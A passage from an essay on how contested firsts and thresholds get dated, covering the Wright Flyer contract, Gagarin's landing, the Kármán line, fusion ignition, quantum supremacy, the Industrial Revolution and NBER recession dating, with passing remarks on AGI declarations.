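Orville's executors sold the Flyer to the United States for one dollar, under a contract that they and the Smithsonian signed on 23 November 1948. *The Smithsonian Contract*, an essay that defends the Wrights, reproduces the full text. The Smithsonian may not publish or display a statement that any aircraft earlier than the Flyer could carry a man under its own power in controlled flight. If it does, and does not correct this within twelve months of a written complaint, ownership of the Flyer returns to the sellers or their successors.

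The executors took the word "capable" from the old quarrel, so the Smithsonian would break the agreement by stating that Langley's machine could have flown, even if it added that the machine never did. A less famous clause requires a label beside the Flyer at all times, calling it the world's first powered machine in which a person made a free, controlled and sustained flight. If someone proved an earlier flight, the Smithsonian would have to keep displaying a label it knew to be false or risk losing the Flyer.

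*Wrong With Wright* (2013), a post on Jonathan Turley's blog, calls a contract that makes a museum deny historical claims "plainly unethical", regardless of who flew first. In a letter that Fox News quoted, John Brown, a researcher who believes that someone flew before the Wrights, compared the Smithsonian's opinion to Bill Gates praising Microsoft products, except that no contract obliges Gates to praise them.

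Tom Crouch, then the senior aeronautics curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, replied that the executors wanted to stop the old feud from reopening. He denied the agreement was secret and hoped that he and his colleagues would have "the courage and the honesty" to accept persuasive new evidence and risk losing the Flyer. *The Smithsonian Contract* adds that donors often set conditions on how museums display their gifts and that nothing in the agreement stops the staff from investigating other claims, though it accepts that the agreement is a deterrent.

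The executors had good reason to distrust the Smithsonian, but their remedy replaced one conflict of interest with another. The Smithsonian, which had a reason to overrate Langley before 1942, now has a reason to reject every candidate before the Wrights, including people who had nothing to do with the feud. A clause about Langley alone would have dealt with the original misconduct. The parties could also have left new claims to outsiders, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2025 when they agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Crouch's hope may be sincere, but it depends on the character of whoever is in charge when the evidence turns up.

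### Gustave Whitehead

The critics' usual example is Gustave Whitehead, a German immigrant in Bridgeport, Connecticut. In August 1901 the *Bridgeport Sunday Herald* reported that he had flown half a mile on the 14th, at a height of up to 50 feet. Whitehead later claimed a flight of seven miles in January 1902. If the newspaper was right, Whitehead flew an aeroplane more than two years before the Wrights did.

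Crouch, in *Not the First?*, concludes that the claim is "not proved". The newspaper held the story for four days and ran it on page five, under a headline decorated with witches on broomsticks. It named two witnesses besides its reporter. An interviewer who went to Bridgeport in 1936 found nobody who remembered one of them, and the other, James Dickie, said he had not been there and thought the story imaginary. Between 1934 and 1974 researchers found 22 more people who recalled seeing Whitehead fly in 1901 or 1902, but they were describing events at least three decades old to interviewers who hoped to prove that he had flown.

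Whitehead's later career counts more heavily against him. None of the powered machines he built after 1902 left the ground, and none resembled the one he said had flown. His main backer, Stanley Beach, did not believe that any of his machines had ever flown. In 1906 *Scientific American* mentioned a blurred photograph of a Whitehead machine in flight, but nobody has found the print. In 2013 Brown announced that he had identified it on the wall in an old picture of an exhibition, but Crouch could not see a flying machine when he looked at an enlargement.

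Crouch's verdict alone would be weak evidence, because his employer stood to lose the Flyer if he decided otherwise. But other people can check his evidence, and some with no such stake have reached the same conclusion. The British aviation historian Charles Gibbs-Smith rejected Whitehead's claims from the 1960s onwards, and Scientific American rejected them again in 2014. Zahm, who remained hostile to the Wrights, offered a reward for photographic proof that someone had flown before them. Curtiss had a strong financial reason to find an earlier aeroplane, and he worked on Langley's wreck and a replica of a French design from 1883. Whitehead's machine would have served his purpose far better if it had already flown half a mile under control.

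The critics are right that the contract makes the Smithsonian's opinion less useful as evidence, but they are probably wrong about Whitehead. There is no good evidence that the contract has kept the wrong name on the label.

An institution free of the contract could still make a poor judgement. In March 2013 Paul Jackson, the editor of the standard reference work *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, declared in its foreword that Whitehead had flown first, relying largely on Brown's website. Jackson had previously written in favour of the Wrights, and told National Geographic (2013) that he now believed he had been wrong.

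Three months later, Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Government Administration* (2013) changed the state's Powered Flight Day to honour Whitehead "rather than the Wright Brothers", according to the act's official summary. Connecticut had an interest of its own, since the day also celebrates the state's aerospace industry. Politicians in Ohio, where the Wrights lived, and North Carolina, where they flew, protested to defend their own states' claims to fame.

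Connecticut's lawmakers had used the foreword to justify the 2013 law, according to General Aviation News' *NAHA calls on Connecticut lawmakers to drop Whitehead claim to first flight* (2015). In April 2015 the publisher of *Jane's* announced that the foreword had been "Mr. Jackson's opinion" and not the company's, but this did not repeal the law. By then, as the New York Times' *First in Flight?* reported, the lawmakers had also passed a resolution recognising the state as first in flight and were considering two more measures in Whitehead's honour.

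### Santos-Dumont and the flight everyone saw

Brazilians learn that Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who lived in Paris, invented the aeroplane. He flew the 14-bis about 60 metres there on 23 October 1906. On 12 November he flew 220 metres in just over 21 seconds under the supervision of the Aéro-Club de France. A monument at the site credits him with the world's first aviation records. His supporters stress that he flew before official observers and took off on wheels without help. The Wrights had started from a 60-foot rail on a remote beach, into a strong wind.

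A demand for public witnesses is a demand for evidence. It was sensible in the autumn of 1906, when the Wrights had yet to fly in public and many people doubted them. But in December 1906 *Scientific American* investigated their claims and accepted them, and in 1908 they flew in front of crowds. Once there is good evidence that the 1903 flights took place, a historian who still insists on official observers is dating official certification rather than flight itself.

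The requirement of unaided take-off concerns the machine itself, and the date depends on how strictly one reads it. The 1903 Flyer ran along its rail under its own power, without a catapult, so it meets a rule against catapults but not one that requires wheels. The best reason to require wheels is that a useful aeroplane should be able to take off from ordinary ground. But it should also be able to turn and stay in the air, and by the end of 1905 the Wrights had one that could, although by then they were launching it with a catapult.

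## Tests written before and after the event: spaceflight, fusion and quantum computing

The arguments about wheels, catapults and official observers began after the aeroplanes had flown, when each side knew which rule would favour its candidate. Writing the test first, an obvious remedy, did not prevent arguments about spaceflight, fusion or quantum computing. The world air-sports federation (FAI) had rules for flight records before Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A US National Academy committee defined fusion ignition in 1997, 25 years before a laboratory achieved it. The physicist John Preskill described quantum supremacy in 2012, seven years before Google claimed it.

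### How Gagarin landed

On 12 April 1961 Gagarin went once around the Earth in Vostok 1, and the Soviet Union timed his flight at 108 minutes. He landed separately from the capsule, ejecting about 7 km above the ground and coming down under his own parachute in a field near the Volga. The engineers had planned this because the capsule's parachute was too small to land a passenger gently.

The plan broke an FAI rule. According to James Oberg's *Red Star in Orbit* (1981), anyone claiming a world record had to take off and land in the craft. The rule makes sense for aeroplanes, since a pilot who bails out has usually lost the aircraft. On 26 May the Soviet central aero club asked the FAI to recognise records for duration, altitude (327 km) and the mass lifted to that altitude (4,725 kg). The club's file, described in the FAI's *History of Manned Spaceflight*, placed the launch site about 320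 km from the real one to keep its location secret. The Soviet account of the landing was also false. History News Network's *Gagarin's Falsified Record* quotes a Soviet sports official's signed statement to the FAI that Gagarin had "landed with the 'Vostok' spaceship".

Reporters already had reason to doubt this. Time's *The Cruise of the Vostok* contrasted one Soviet account, which suggested that Gagarin had landed in the capsule, with another in which he came down on his feet in a glade. When a Western journalist asked him at a press conference how he had landed, Gagarin consulted an official and then praised the spacecraft's designer for making both kinds of landing possible, but did not say which he had used.

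Three months after the flight, the FAI met in Paris to consider the records. By Oberg's account, its officials demanded documents showing that Gagarin had landed inside the ship, and the Soviet delegates called the demand insulting. After five hours, the officials gave in and certified the Soviet version. Soviet spokesmen then cited the certificate as independent proof of how he had landed, although the FAI had only their word for it. Soviet sources later contradicted this version. In 1962 another cosmonaut, Pavel Popovich, remarked, "Like Titov and Gagarin, I landed outside the ship", and in 1971 a book by a leading Soviet space journalist described Gagarin and his capsule landing in different fields.

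The FAI's *Let's go!* (2021), an article for the flight's 60th anniversary, acknowledges early concerns about the landing but says the federation "duly amended the rules" and then ratified the records. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the Soviet statement. If the FAI had openly changed the rule to allow an ejection, Soviet officials would have had little reason to keep hiding the ejection. More likely, the FAI accepted a false account in 1961 and relaxed the rule afterwards.

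The relaxed rule appears in the astronautics section of the federation's *Sporting Code*. The 2009 edition allows a spacecraft's crew to land by any method described in detail in the pre-flight plan (FAI, 2009). Crews of spaceplanes, which can also fly in the atmosphere, must stay inside. Under another clause, a flight is uncompleted if a crew member leaves the ship for good along the way. That clause alone would still disqualify Gagarin, so the permission for spacecraft presumably overrides it. The relaxed rule still requires openness about the landing method, which the Soviet Union did not provide.

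Enforcing the old rule would have delayed the date of the first completed human spaceflight by about three weeks, to 5 May 1961, when the American Alan Shepard flew to 187 km and landed inside his capsule. The first completed orbital flight would have been John Glenn's in February 1962, because Gherman Titov, who orbited in August 1961, had also parachuted. Historians have sensibly adopted neither date. Gagarin had gone into orbit and returned alive, and how he descended the last 7 km affected only whether he qualified for a sporting record. The Soviet delegate in Paris rightly made much the same argument when he protested that the whole world had accepted the flight, although he was using it to avoid a question about the landing.

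### Where space begins

Gagarin reached 327 km, far above any commonly used boundary of space, so nobody has to choose one to date his flight. The choice matters for people who fly between 80 and 100 km. The FAI puts the edge of space at 100 km, the Kármán line, while American agencies use 50 miles, or about 80 km. Countries have never agreed on a legal boundary, according to *Where does airspace end and where does outer space begin?*, a page by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator.

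The physics behind the Kármán line explains why. An aircraft in thinner air must fly faster to get enough lift from its wings. As it approaches the speed of a satellite, its curved path around the Earth carries more of its weight and the wings carry less. Bérend (2024), in *The Kármán line definition*, a presentation to the FAI's astronautics commission, expresses the share of the weight that no longer needs lift as

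k = (speed ÷ orbital speed)²

For a craft flying just fast enough to stay up, k rises gradually from 95% at about 87 km to 99% at about 97 km. Bérend notes that choosing a value of k would give a precise boundary but would be as arbitrary as rounding to 100 km.

The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell thinks the evidence supports a lower line. He calculates in *Does Space Start at 80 km?* (2019) that gravity begins to outweigh aerodynamic forces on a satellite at orbital speed between 70 and 90 km in almost all cases. Satellites on elongated orbits often survive if their lowest point is at 80 km or above, but never if it is below that. The FAI accepted in its *Statement about the Karman Line* (2018) that there was a "compelling scientific case" for moving the line to 80 km. Its commission was still discussing a modernised definition six years later, according to the *2024 ICARE Plenary Meeting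 Minutes* (2024).

| Flight | Greatest altitude | In space at 50 miles? | In space at 100 km? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagarin, 1961 | 327 km | Yes | Yes |
| 11 flights of the X-15 rocket plane, 1960s | 80–100 km | Yes | No |
| 2 further X-15 flights, 1963 | Over 100 km | Yes | Yes |
| Richard Branson, Virgin Galactic, July 2021 | About 86 km | Yes | No |
| Jeff Bezos, Blue Origin, July 2021 | About 107 km | Yes | Yes |

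Reaching space and earning the title of astronaut are separate tests. From 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded commercial astronaut wings, a badge for crew members who flew above 50 miles on private spacecraft. On 20 July 2021, the day Bezos flew, the FAA (2021) issued an order that added the condition that crew members do something in flight that was essential to public safety or contributed to the safety of human spaceflight. Bezos's capsule flew itself, so he did not seem to qualify. The order also allowed honorary awards and let the agency change the criteria "at any time" to protect the badge's prestige. SpaceNews described the order as the first formal update since the programme began.

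The new condition lasted less than five months. In December the FAA (2021) announced that it would stop issuing wings and, from 2022, would instead list on its website everyone who passed 50 miles on a flight it had licensed. Dunn (2021) reported for the Associated Press that all 15 people who had flown on private American flights that year would still get their wings. Bezos therefore received wings even though he appeared not to meet the written criteria. In 2025 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, denied that a Blue Origin crew were astronauts, citing FAA criteria that the agency had cancelled more than three years earlier.

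The altitude requirement was easy to apply because instruments measure altitude and the 50-mile threshold did not change. Once tourists could buy a flight, however, reaching that altitude no longer identified the people the badge was meant to honour, and the FAA struggled with the part of the test meant to reflect merit.

### Ignition and the choice of input

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The heated walls give off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen until some of its nuclei fuse and release energy. The 1997 National Academy committee, which was reviewing plans for the facility, defined ignition as a gain greater than 1, where

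gain = fusion energy out ÷ laser energy in

On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and fusion released 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5. The laboratory announced ignition.

However, the facility drew roughly 300 MJ of electricity from the grid to produce those 2.05 MJ of light. Measured against that electricity, the gain is 3.15 ÷ 300, or about 0.01. A power station that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need 750 MJ of fusion energy per shot just to run these lasers, nearly 240 times what the December shot released.

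Both calculations are correct, and the input could also be measured at other points. Not all the laser light becomes X-rays, the capsule absorbs only some of the X-rays, and much of the energy it absorbs blows off its outer shell. Measuring the input closer to the fuel therefore gives an earlier date for the gain passing 1.

| Energy counted as input | When gain first passed 1 |
|---|---|
| Energy that reached the fuel | 2013 |
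| Energy that the capsule absorbed | August 2021 |
| Laser energy delivered to the target | December 2022 |
| Electricity from the grid | Not yet |

The grid figure is a fair objection to the claim that the 2022 announcement meant fusion power was close, but a poor reason to redate ignition. The US government built NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them, and its designers did not try to make the lasers efficient. The committee had chosen laser energy as the denominator long before the successful shot, so the laboratory did not pick an easy one afterwards.

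The definition was useful even before the laboratory met it. On 8 August 2021 a shot released more than 1.3 MJ, eight times as much as the experiments of that spring. The lasers had delivered about 1.9 MJ, so the gain was only about 0.7. In its press release, reproduced in Hall (2021), *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition*, the laboratory described its researchers only as "at the threshold" of ignition. Without an agreed number, a laboratory with "ignition" in its facility's name might well have announced success after an eightfold increase.

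Many physicists still use "ignition" in its older sense, to mean the point at which fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, so that the burn sustains itself. This is a form of the Lawson criterion, named after the engineer John Lawson. In 2022 the laboratory's scientists published an analysis concluding that the August 2021 shot had already met this criterion. By that standard, ignition came 16 months earlier. The Lawson criterion is arguably more informative about what happened inside the capsule, but researchers have to infer it from several measurements and a model, whereas the 1997 test compares only two energies. The laboratory was wise to use the simpler test for its public claim.

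Later shots have further supported the announcement. The laboratory repeated ignition in the summer of 2023, which Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* called "the second step down a very long road". On 7 April 2025, 2.08 MJ of laser energy produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to the laboratory's annual report (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That was still the record in February 2026, when Vincent Tang, who oversees the facility, told a meeting of its users that they were "firmly in the age of ignition", according to a laboratory news report (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Measured against 300 MJ from the grid, the gain would be only about 0.03.

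*National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reported that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the facility's laser energy. In April, the NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, approved an upgrade to make the lasers more powerful. Even if NIF never reached a gain of 1 again, the December 2022 shot would still have reached it.

### 200 seconds against 10,000 years

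Preskill proposed the term "quantum supremacy" for the point at which quantum computers can do things that ordinary, or classical, computers cannot, whether or not those things are useful. Many researchers now prefer the more neutral "quantum advantage".

Google announced in October 2019 that its Sycamore processor had crossed the threshold. Sycamore had 53 working qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Google's researchers ran a randomly chosen sequence of operations on them and then measured them, which gave a string of 53 zeros and ones. Quantum interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task, called random circuit sampling, is to produce strings with roughly the right frequencies. Sycamore produced a million strings in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task.

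IBM, which had built Summit and was developing quantum computers of its own, put the figure at 2.5 days. The two estimates differed because of storage. A complete description of 53 qubits takes 2⁵³ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion. At eight bytes each, they fill 72 petabytes, far more than Summit's working memory could hold, so Google had assumed a method that uses less memory but takes much longer. IBM proposed to keep the numbers on Summit's disks, which held 250 petabytes. Each additional qubit doubles the storage needed, so 55 qubits would have required 288 petabytes, more than the disks could hold.

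Neither company had tested its estimate for the full task. Even if IBM was right, Sycamore was about 1,000 times faster than Summit. IBM argued that this did not meet Preskill's definition, which referred to tasks classical computers cannot do, because Summit could finish the job in two and a half days. Preskill had not said how slow a classical computer must be before a task counts as out of reach, so each company could claim to be using his definition.

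Researchers later disproved Google's estimate. In 2022 a group in China reported producing samples of comparable quality in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors, and by 2024 another group had beaten Sycamore's time with 1,432 of them. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) lists the original supremacy task as one that classical computers have since solved.

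### How a threshold can be uncrossed

The gain of the December 2022 fusion shot is a ratio of two energies from one event, so no later discovery about lasers can change it. But Google's claim compared Sycamore with the best possible classical method, including methods nobody had thought of. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) points out that all such experiments depend on estimates of how well the best classical algorithm could do, as well as on statistical checks of the samples and assumptions about noise.

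A classical computer can catch up in two ways, which have different consequences for the date. If engineers build a faster supercomputer in 2024, Sycamore may still have been ahead in 2019. If a mathematician finds a better method that would have run on the computers of 2019, Google's comparison was already wrong when it was published. The 15-hour simulation owed most of its speed to a better method. Summit had more than 27,000 graphics processors, so it could probably have run the simulation in 2019 if anyone had known the method.

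Google could have protected its date from later discoveries by claiming only to have beaten the best classical method known at the time. The dispute would then be about whether IBM's use of disks counted as known. But that threshold depends on how hard people have tried to find classical methods, and almost any new problem looks difficult for classical computers until programmers have spent a few years on it.

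Checking the quantum computer's answers is difficult too. Google used a score called the cross-entropy benchmark:

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits, and the ideal probability of a string is how often a perfect machine would produce it. Random guesses have an average ideal probability of 1 ÷ 2ⁿ, so they score 0. A perfect machine scores about 1. Google estimated that Sycamore scored about 0.002 on its hardest circuits, which is tiny but distinguishable from guessing with enough samples. Calculating the score requires finding the ideal probabilities by classical simulation, which is impossible if the task is beyond classical computers. Google therefore checked smaller and simplified circuits and extrapolated to the full ones.

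Critics call this "a proxy of a proxy", according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved* (2026), which replies that astronomers also infer black holes from indirect signs. Hagar argues in *The Quantum Advantage Bind* that nobody, including the builders, can tell whether the machine is right beyond the range that can be checked. Hagar accepts that cryptographic protocols could in principle let a classical computer check a quantum one, but notes that no demonstration of advantage has used them. Hagar is right that results beyond the checkable range are not certain, but if a machine's errors grow predictably across every size that researchers can check, a sudden failure just past the last checkable size would need explaining.

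### Where the quantum claims stand in 2026

Quantum computers have improved along with the classical methods. In March 2025, researchers in China presented Zuchongzhi-3, a 105-qubit processor. Physics World's *Quantum computers extend lead over classical machines in random circuit sampling* (2025) reported that the processor completed in minutes a task that would take the most powerful supercomputers billions of years, but warned that some earlier claims had weakened as classical algorithms improved.

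In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that about two years ago the sampling experiments began to clearly beat what any existing classical computer can easily simulate, "absent a breakthrough in classical algorithms". He was answering Hagar, who had cited a simulation method from October 2025 as fatal to the experiments. Aaronson points out that the method still takes exponential time.

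Quantum Frontiers' *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), a series of blog posts, sets three conditions: the machine must solve the task correctly, its advantage must grow with the size of the problem, and it must beat the best classical attempt in practice. It concludes that the experiments meet them. A longer paper with the same title (2026) describes an informal poll in which fewer than half of the scientists working on quantum computing thought that anyone had achieved an advantage. The main reason seemed to be that classical simulations had caught up with Google's 2019 experiment. This is a good reason to doubt the 2019 date, but it says little about machines with twice as many qubits.

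Claims about other tasks are less secure. In 2025 the company D-Wave announced that its machine had simulated quantum dynamics that would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly a million years to simulate. By May 2026 researchers had challenged the claim using classical methods, and the news site ForkLog reported that the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, considered earlier claims of quantum supremacy "in question".

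In July 2026 IBM, which had disputed Google's claim, declared a "quantum advantage era", citing three papers. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) found that only one of the three backed an explicit claim of advantage with theoretical arguments that the task is hard for classical computers. The other two reported that the classical methods their researchers tried became unreliable, but other classical methods might still work.

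Researchers have also begun to improve the procedure for judging claims of quantum advantage. In *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the physicist Peter Love complained that the field had no clear protocol for proposing, claiming and challenging an advantage. IBM now points to a public tracker of candidate results, where it expects the contest between quantum and classical methods to continue. The tracker should expose weak claims sooner, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered classical method.

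Some critics now apply a stricter test. The Quantum Insider describes how, after the first claims, discomfort with random circuit sampling, which solves no problem that anyone needs solved, grew into an informal demand that quantum computers be useful. That demand is reasonable, but Preskill's threshold did not include usefulness. Quantum computers have probably crossed his threshold, and by Aaronson's reckoning they did so closer to 2024 than to 2019.

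### What held and what people reopened

| Threshold | What held | What people reopened |
|---|---|---|
| First human spaceflight | Gagarin reached orbit and returned alive | Whether he had to land in his craft |
| Edge of space | The measured altitudes | Whether 100 km is the right line, and what a passenger must do to earn wings |
| Fusion ignition | A gain above 1, counting laser energy as the input | Whether to count electricity from the grid instead |
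| Quantum supremacy | Sycamore's 200 seconds | How fast a classical computer could be, and whether the task should be useful |

Writing the test in advance worked best for ignition, because the committee specified two measurable quantities and a numerical threshold. People could still say they cared about something else, such as electricity, but not that the laboratory had missed its target. The FAI's landing rule was just as explicit, but it was written for aeroplanes, and enforcing it would have denied Gagarin a record for reasons that had little to do with reaching space. A benchmark for AGI could fail in the same way if its designers wrote it for an older kind of system.

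Preskill named and described the threshold but gave no procedure for testing whether a machine had crossed it. He could have required a quantum computer to finish a task at least 1,000 times faster than any classical program that a challenger could actually run within a year of the claim. Google and IBM would still have disagreed in October 2019 under that rule, but IBM could have responded by running its simulation on Summit for two and a half days.

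## Dating a gradual change from its effects: the Industrial Revolution and recessions

The Industrial Revolution has no single moment comparable to Google's Sycamore calculation, which ran at a known time, whatever people later concluded about it. Most historians agree that the British economy changed profoundly between about 1750 and 1850, but they have to date the change from its effects, such as patents, factory output and national income, which began growing faster at different times. Economists face a smaller version of this problem with recessions. In the United States, they leave the dating to a standing committee, which waits months before announcing a date.

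### How the Industrial Revolution got its dates

Some people noticed the Industrial Revolution while it was happening. In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the past thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, quotes him to dispute the claim by some scholars that contemporaries missed the Industrial Revolution altogether. But Mokyr adds that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress would last, and some economists of the time expected it to stop. If it had stopped, historians might now remember the 1770s as a period of growth in the cotton industry rather than the start of an industrial revolution.

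French-speaking writers were using the term "industrial revolution" by the 1830s, but it became popular only after Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* appeared posthumously in 1884. Toynbee began with a survey of "England in 1760", when, he said, none of the great mechanical inventions had yet arrived. He organized the course around three economists, and 1760 represented the England of the earliest, Adam Smith. The famous starting date therefore comes partly from how he organized his lectures. It also fits awkwardly with his view that the essence of the revolution was competition replacing medieval regulation of trade, a process with no obvious first year.

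In 1948 the historian T. S. Ashton gave the period the dates that textbooks still use, 1760 to 1830. These dates span the reigns of George III and George IV, which is a good reason not to treat them as measurements. In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow described a much sharper change, a "take-off" in the late eighteenth century when investment and growth jumped within a short time and growth then sustained itself. Unlike Ashton's dates, Rostow's take-off can be tested, because a jump in national growth should appear in the figures.

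### How the growth figures fell

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole seemed to find such a jump in 1962, when they published estimates of British national income back to the late seventeenth century. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, quotes their conclusion that after 1785 output per head grew at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the century. Nicholas Crafts re-examined the estimates in a book of 1985 and found much slower growth. Mokyr sets the two series side by side:

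| Period | Growth in income per head, Deane and Cole | Growth in income per head, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44% a year | 0.3% a year |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98% | 1.98% |

Crafts's estimate of the growth rate of output per head is about two-thirds lower than Deane and Cole's, both before and after 1800. Wrigley calculates that output per head rose by 29% from 1760 to 1831 on Crafts's figures, compared with 87% on Deane and Cole's.

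The earlier acceleration came partly from the way researchers had filled gaps in the data. Knick Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, explains that Deane and Cole had no direct figures for most of the eighteenth-century economy. They estimated the output of farming and services from population, and the output of the main exporting industries from the volume of foreign trade. Trade grew quickly in the 1780s and 1790s, so their index of national output did too. Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial production had a similar flaw. According to Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, Hoffmann in effect assumed that industries he had no data for, together about as large as cotton, had grown as fast as cotton.

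The main problem in estimating growth for the early nineteenth century was adjusting for prices. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, says that Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real ones. An estimate from the early 1980s that relied on their work put total output growth at 2.7% a year for 1801–30, compared with the modern estimate of 1.62%.

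These revisions remove the evidence for a sharp start. A historian using Deane and Cole's figures could date the start to 1785. In Crafts's figures, output per head grew by 0.31% a year in 1700–60 and by 0.35% in 1780–1801, a difference too small to count as a break given how rough the data are. Growth first clearly accelerated after 1830, when Ashton's period ends.

The revisions also implied that Britain's economy was larger in 1760 than previously thought, because they lowered growth after that date while estimates for the mid-nineteenth century barely changed. Wrigley puts national output in 1760 about 60% higher than Deane and Cole had supposed. If Britain was already that productive, it had probably overtaken most of its neighbours well before the famous inventions.

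The new figures have critics too. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell faster than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so the industry must have produced more. He estimated that the whole economy grew by about 1.4% a year between 1760 and 1801, against Crafts's 1%, which compounds to a 75% increase over the period instead of 49%. However, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt the national accounts from output data in 2015. They found that growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century was slightly slower than even Crafts and Harley had estimated, so the case against a Rostow-style take-off looks strong.

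### Why a national average moves late

Slow national growth is compatible with very fast change in a few industries. Cotton output grew by 1.4% a year in 1700–60 and by 7.6% in 1760–1800, while leather went only from 0.25% to 0.57%. Mokyr shows with a simple example why the national figure barely moved. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year, while the traditional sector makes up the other 90% and grows by 1%. Then

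national growth = (modern share × 4%) + (traditional share × 1%)

At the start this gives 1.3%. The modern sector is growing faster, so its share rises every year, and the two sectors become equal in size after about 75 years.

The example also shows that a date based on national growth can be arbitrary. National growth passes 1.5% about 20 years after the modern sector begins to pull away, 2% after about 51 years and 2.5% after about 75. Nothing special happens in any of those years, since each sector's growth rate stays constant throughout. Yet a historian who dated the revolution to the year when growth reached 2% would place it three decades later than one who chose 1.5%.

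### What Berg and Hudson thought the averages hid

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson went further in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990). They argued that Crafts was wrong to look for the revolution in national accounts, because these cannot show whether work, technology and society changed fundamentally. They pointed to four changes that they thought unique to the period: new techniques and ways of organising production, the use of women's and children's labour, the specialisation of regions, and population growth.

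Berg and Hudson also doubted Crafts's numbers. He relied on occupational tables whose co-author, Peter Lindert, had warned that the errors for large groups could reach 60%. The tables came mainly from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, chemicals and engineering, among others, and small new firms often left no records. Berg and Hudson suspected that these gaps led him to underestimate growth.

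Their best argument is that statistical tests of output can miss industrialisation. Crafts had applied such tests to industrial output in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in the trend rate of growth only in Britain and Hungary. Germany showed no such rise, yet few people would conclude that it failed to industrialise. The lack of a dramatic break in the British results is therefore weak evidence that nothing dramatic happened there.

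Broadberry's later estimates still show slow growth, so the complaint about data has lost some of its force. The complaint about what to measure has held up better. Mokyr cites a local study of south Staffordshire, where coal-fired blast furnaces arrived in 1766. Within a generation they had lit the night sky, darkened the day with smoke and given the district its name, the Black Country. A national average that hardly moved before 1830 is a poor guide to what happened there. Crafts and Harley wrote in 1992 that industrial innovations "did create a genuine Industrial Revolution", so the two sides disagree more about what the term should measure than about events.

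But Berg and Hudson do not rescue a single starting date. If the revolution happened region by region and trade by trade, south Staffordshire's began in 1766, Lancashire's in the 1770s, and parts of southern England hardly had one. The measures that historians have used give a similar spread:

| What changed | When |
|---|---|
| Number of patents | Sharp rise from the late 1750s |
| Famous inventions | 1769, when James Watt patented his separate condenser for steam engines and Richard Arkwright his water frame for spinning cotton |
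| Investment | Gradual rise from 1770 to 1840, with the clearest break in the railway age |
| Real wages, while population also grew | After about 1825 |
| Income per head | After about 1830, on Crafts's figures |

The dates at the top mark inventions, and those at the bottom, about seventy years later, mark when the average person eventually benefited from them.

### Electricity and the productivity figures

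The economist Paul David studied a similar delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Economists were then puzzled that computers had spread through offices without any visible effect on productivity, and David used the history of electric power to explain why.

Inventors had produced a usable light bulb by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London a few years later. Yet a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, as History News Network puts it in an account of David's paper. By then only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

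Low adoption was part of the explanation, and factory design was another part. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so its owners stacked the floors close around the engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out new buildings to suit the flow of work, which meant abandoning factories that still functioned. David placed the main gain in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

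Steam had taken even longer to affect productivity. Crafts estimates that it added no more than 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, although Watt's patent dates from near the start of that period.

Dating a technology from productivity figures can produce a date that is too early as well as one that is too late. Crafts quotes estimates that American productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 0.4% a year between 1855 and 1890 and by 1.3% between 1890 and 1905. Electricity is very unlikely to have caused most of that acceleration, because it still drove so few machines in 1900. But someone who expected electricity to transform the economy could have credited it with the faster growth and dated the electrical age two decades too early. Economists who look for AGI in national productivity figures could make either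 mistake.

### The committee that dates recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, published its first dates for American booms and slumps in 1929. The US Commerce Department began printing the NBER's dates in 1961, without endorsing them, and the government has never compiled a rival list. Since 1978, the dates have been set by the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee, a group of academic economists appointed by the NBER's president.

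The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists six monthly indicators that it consults:

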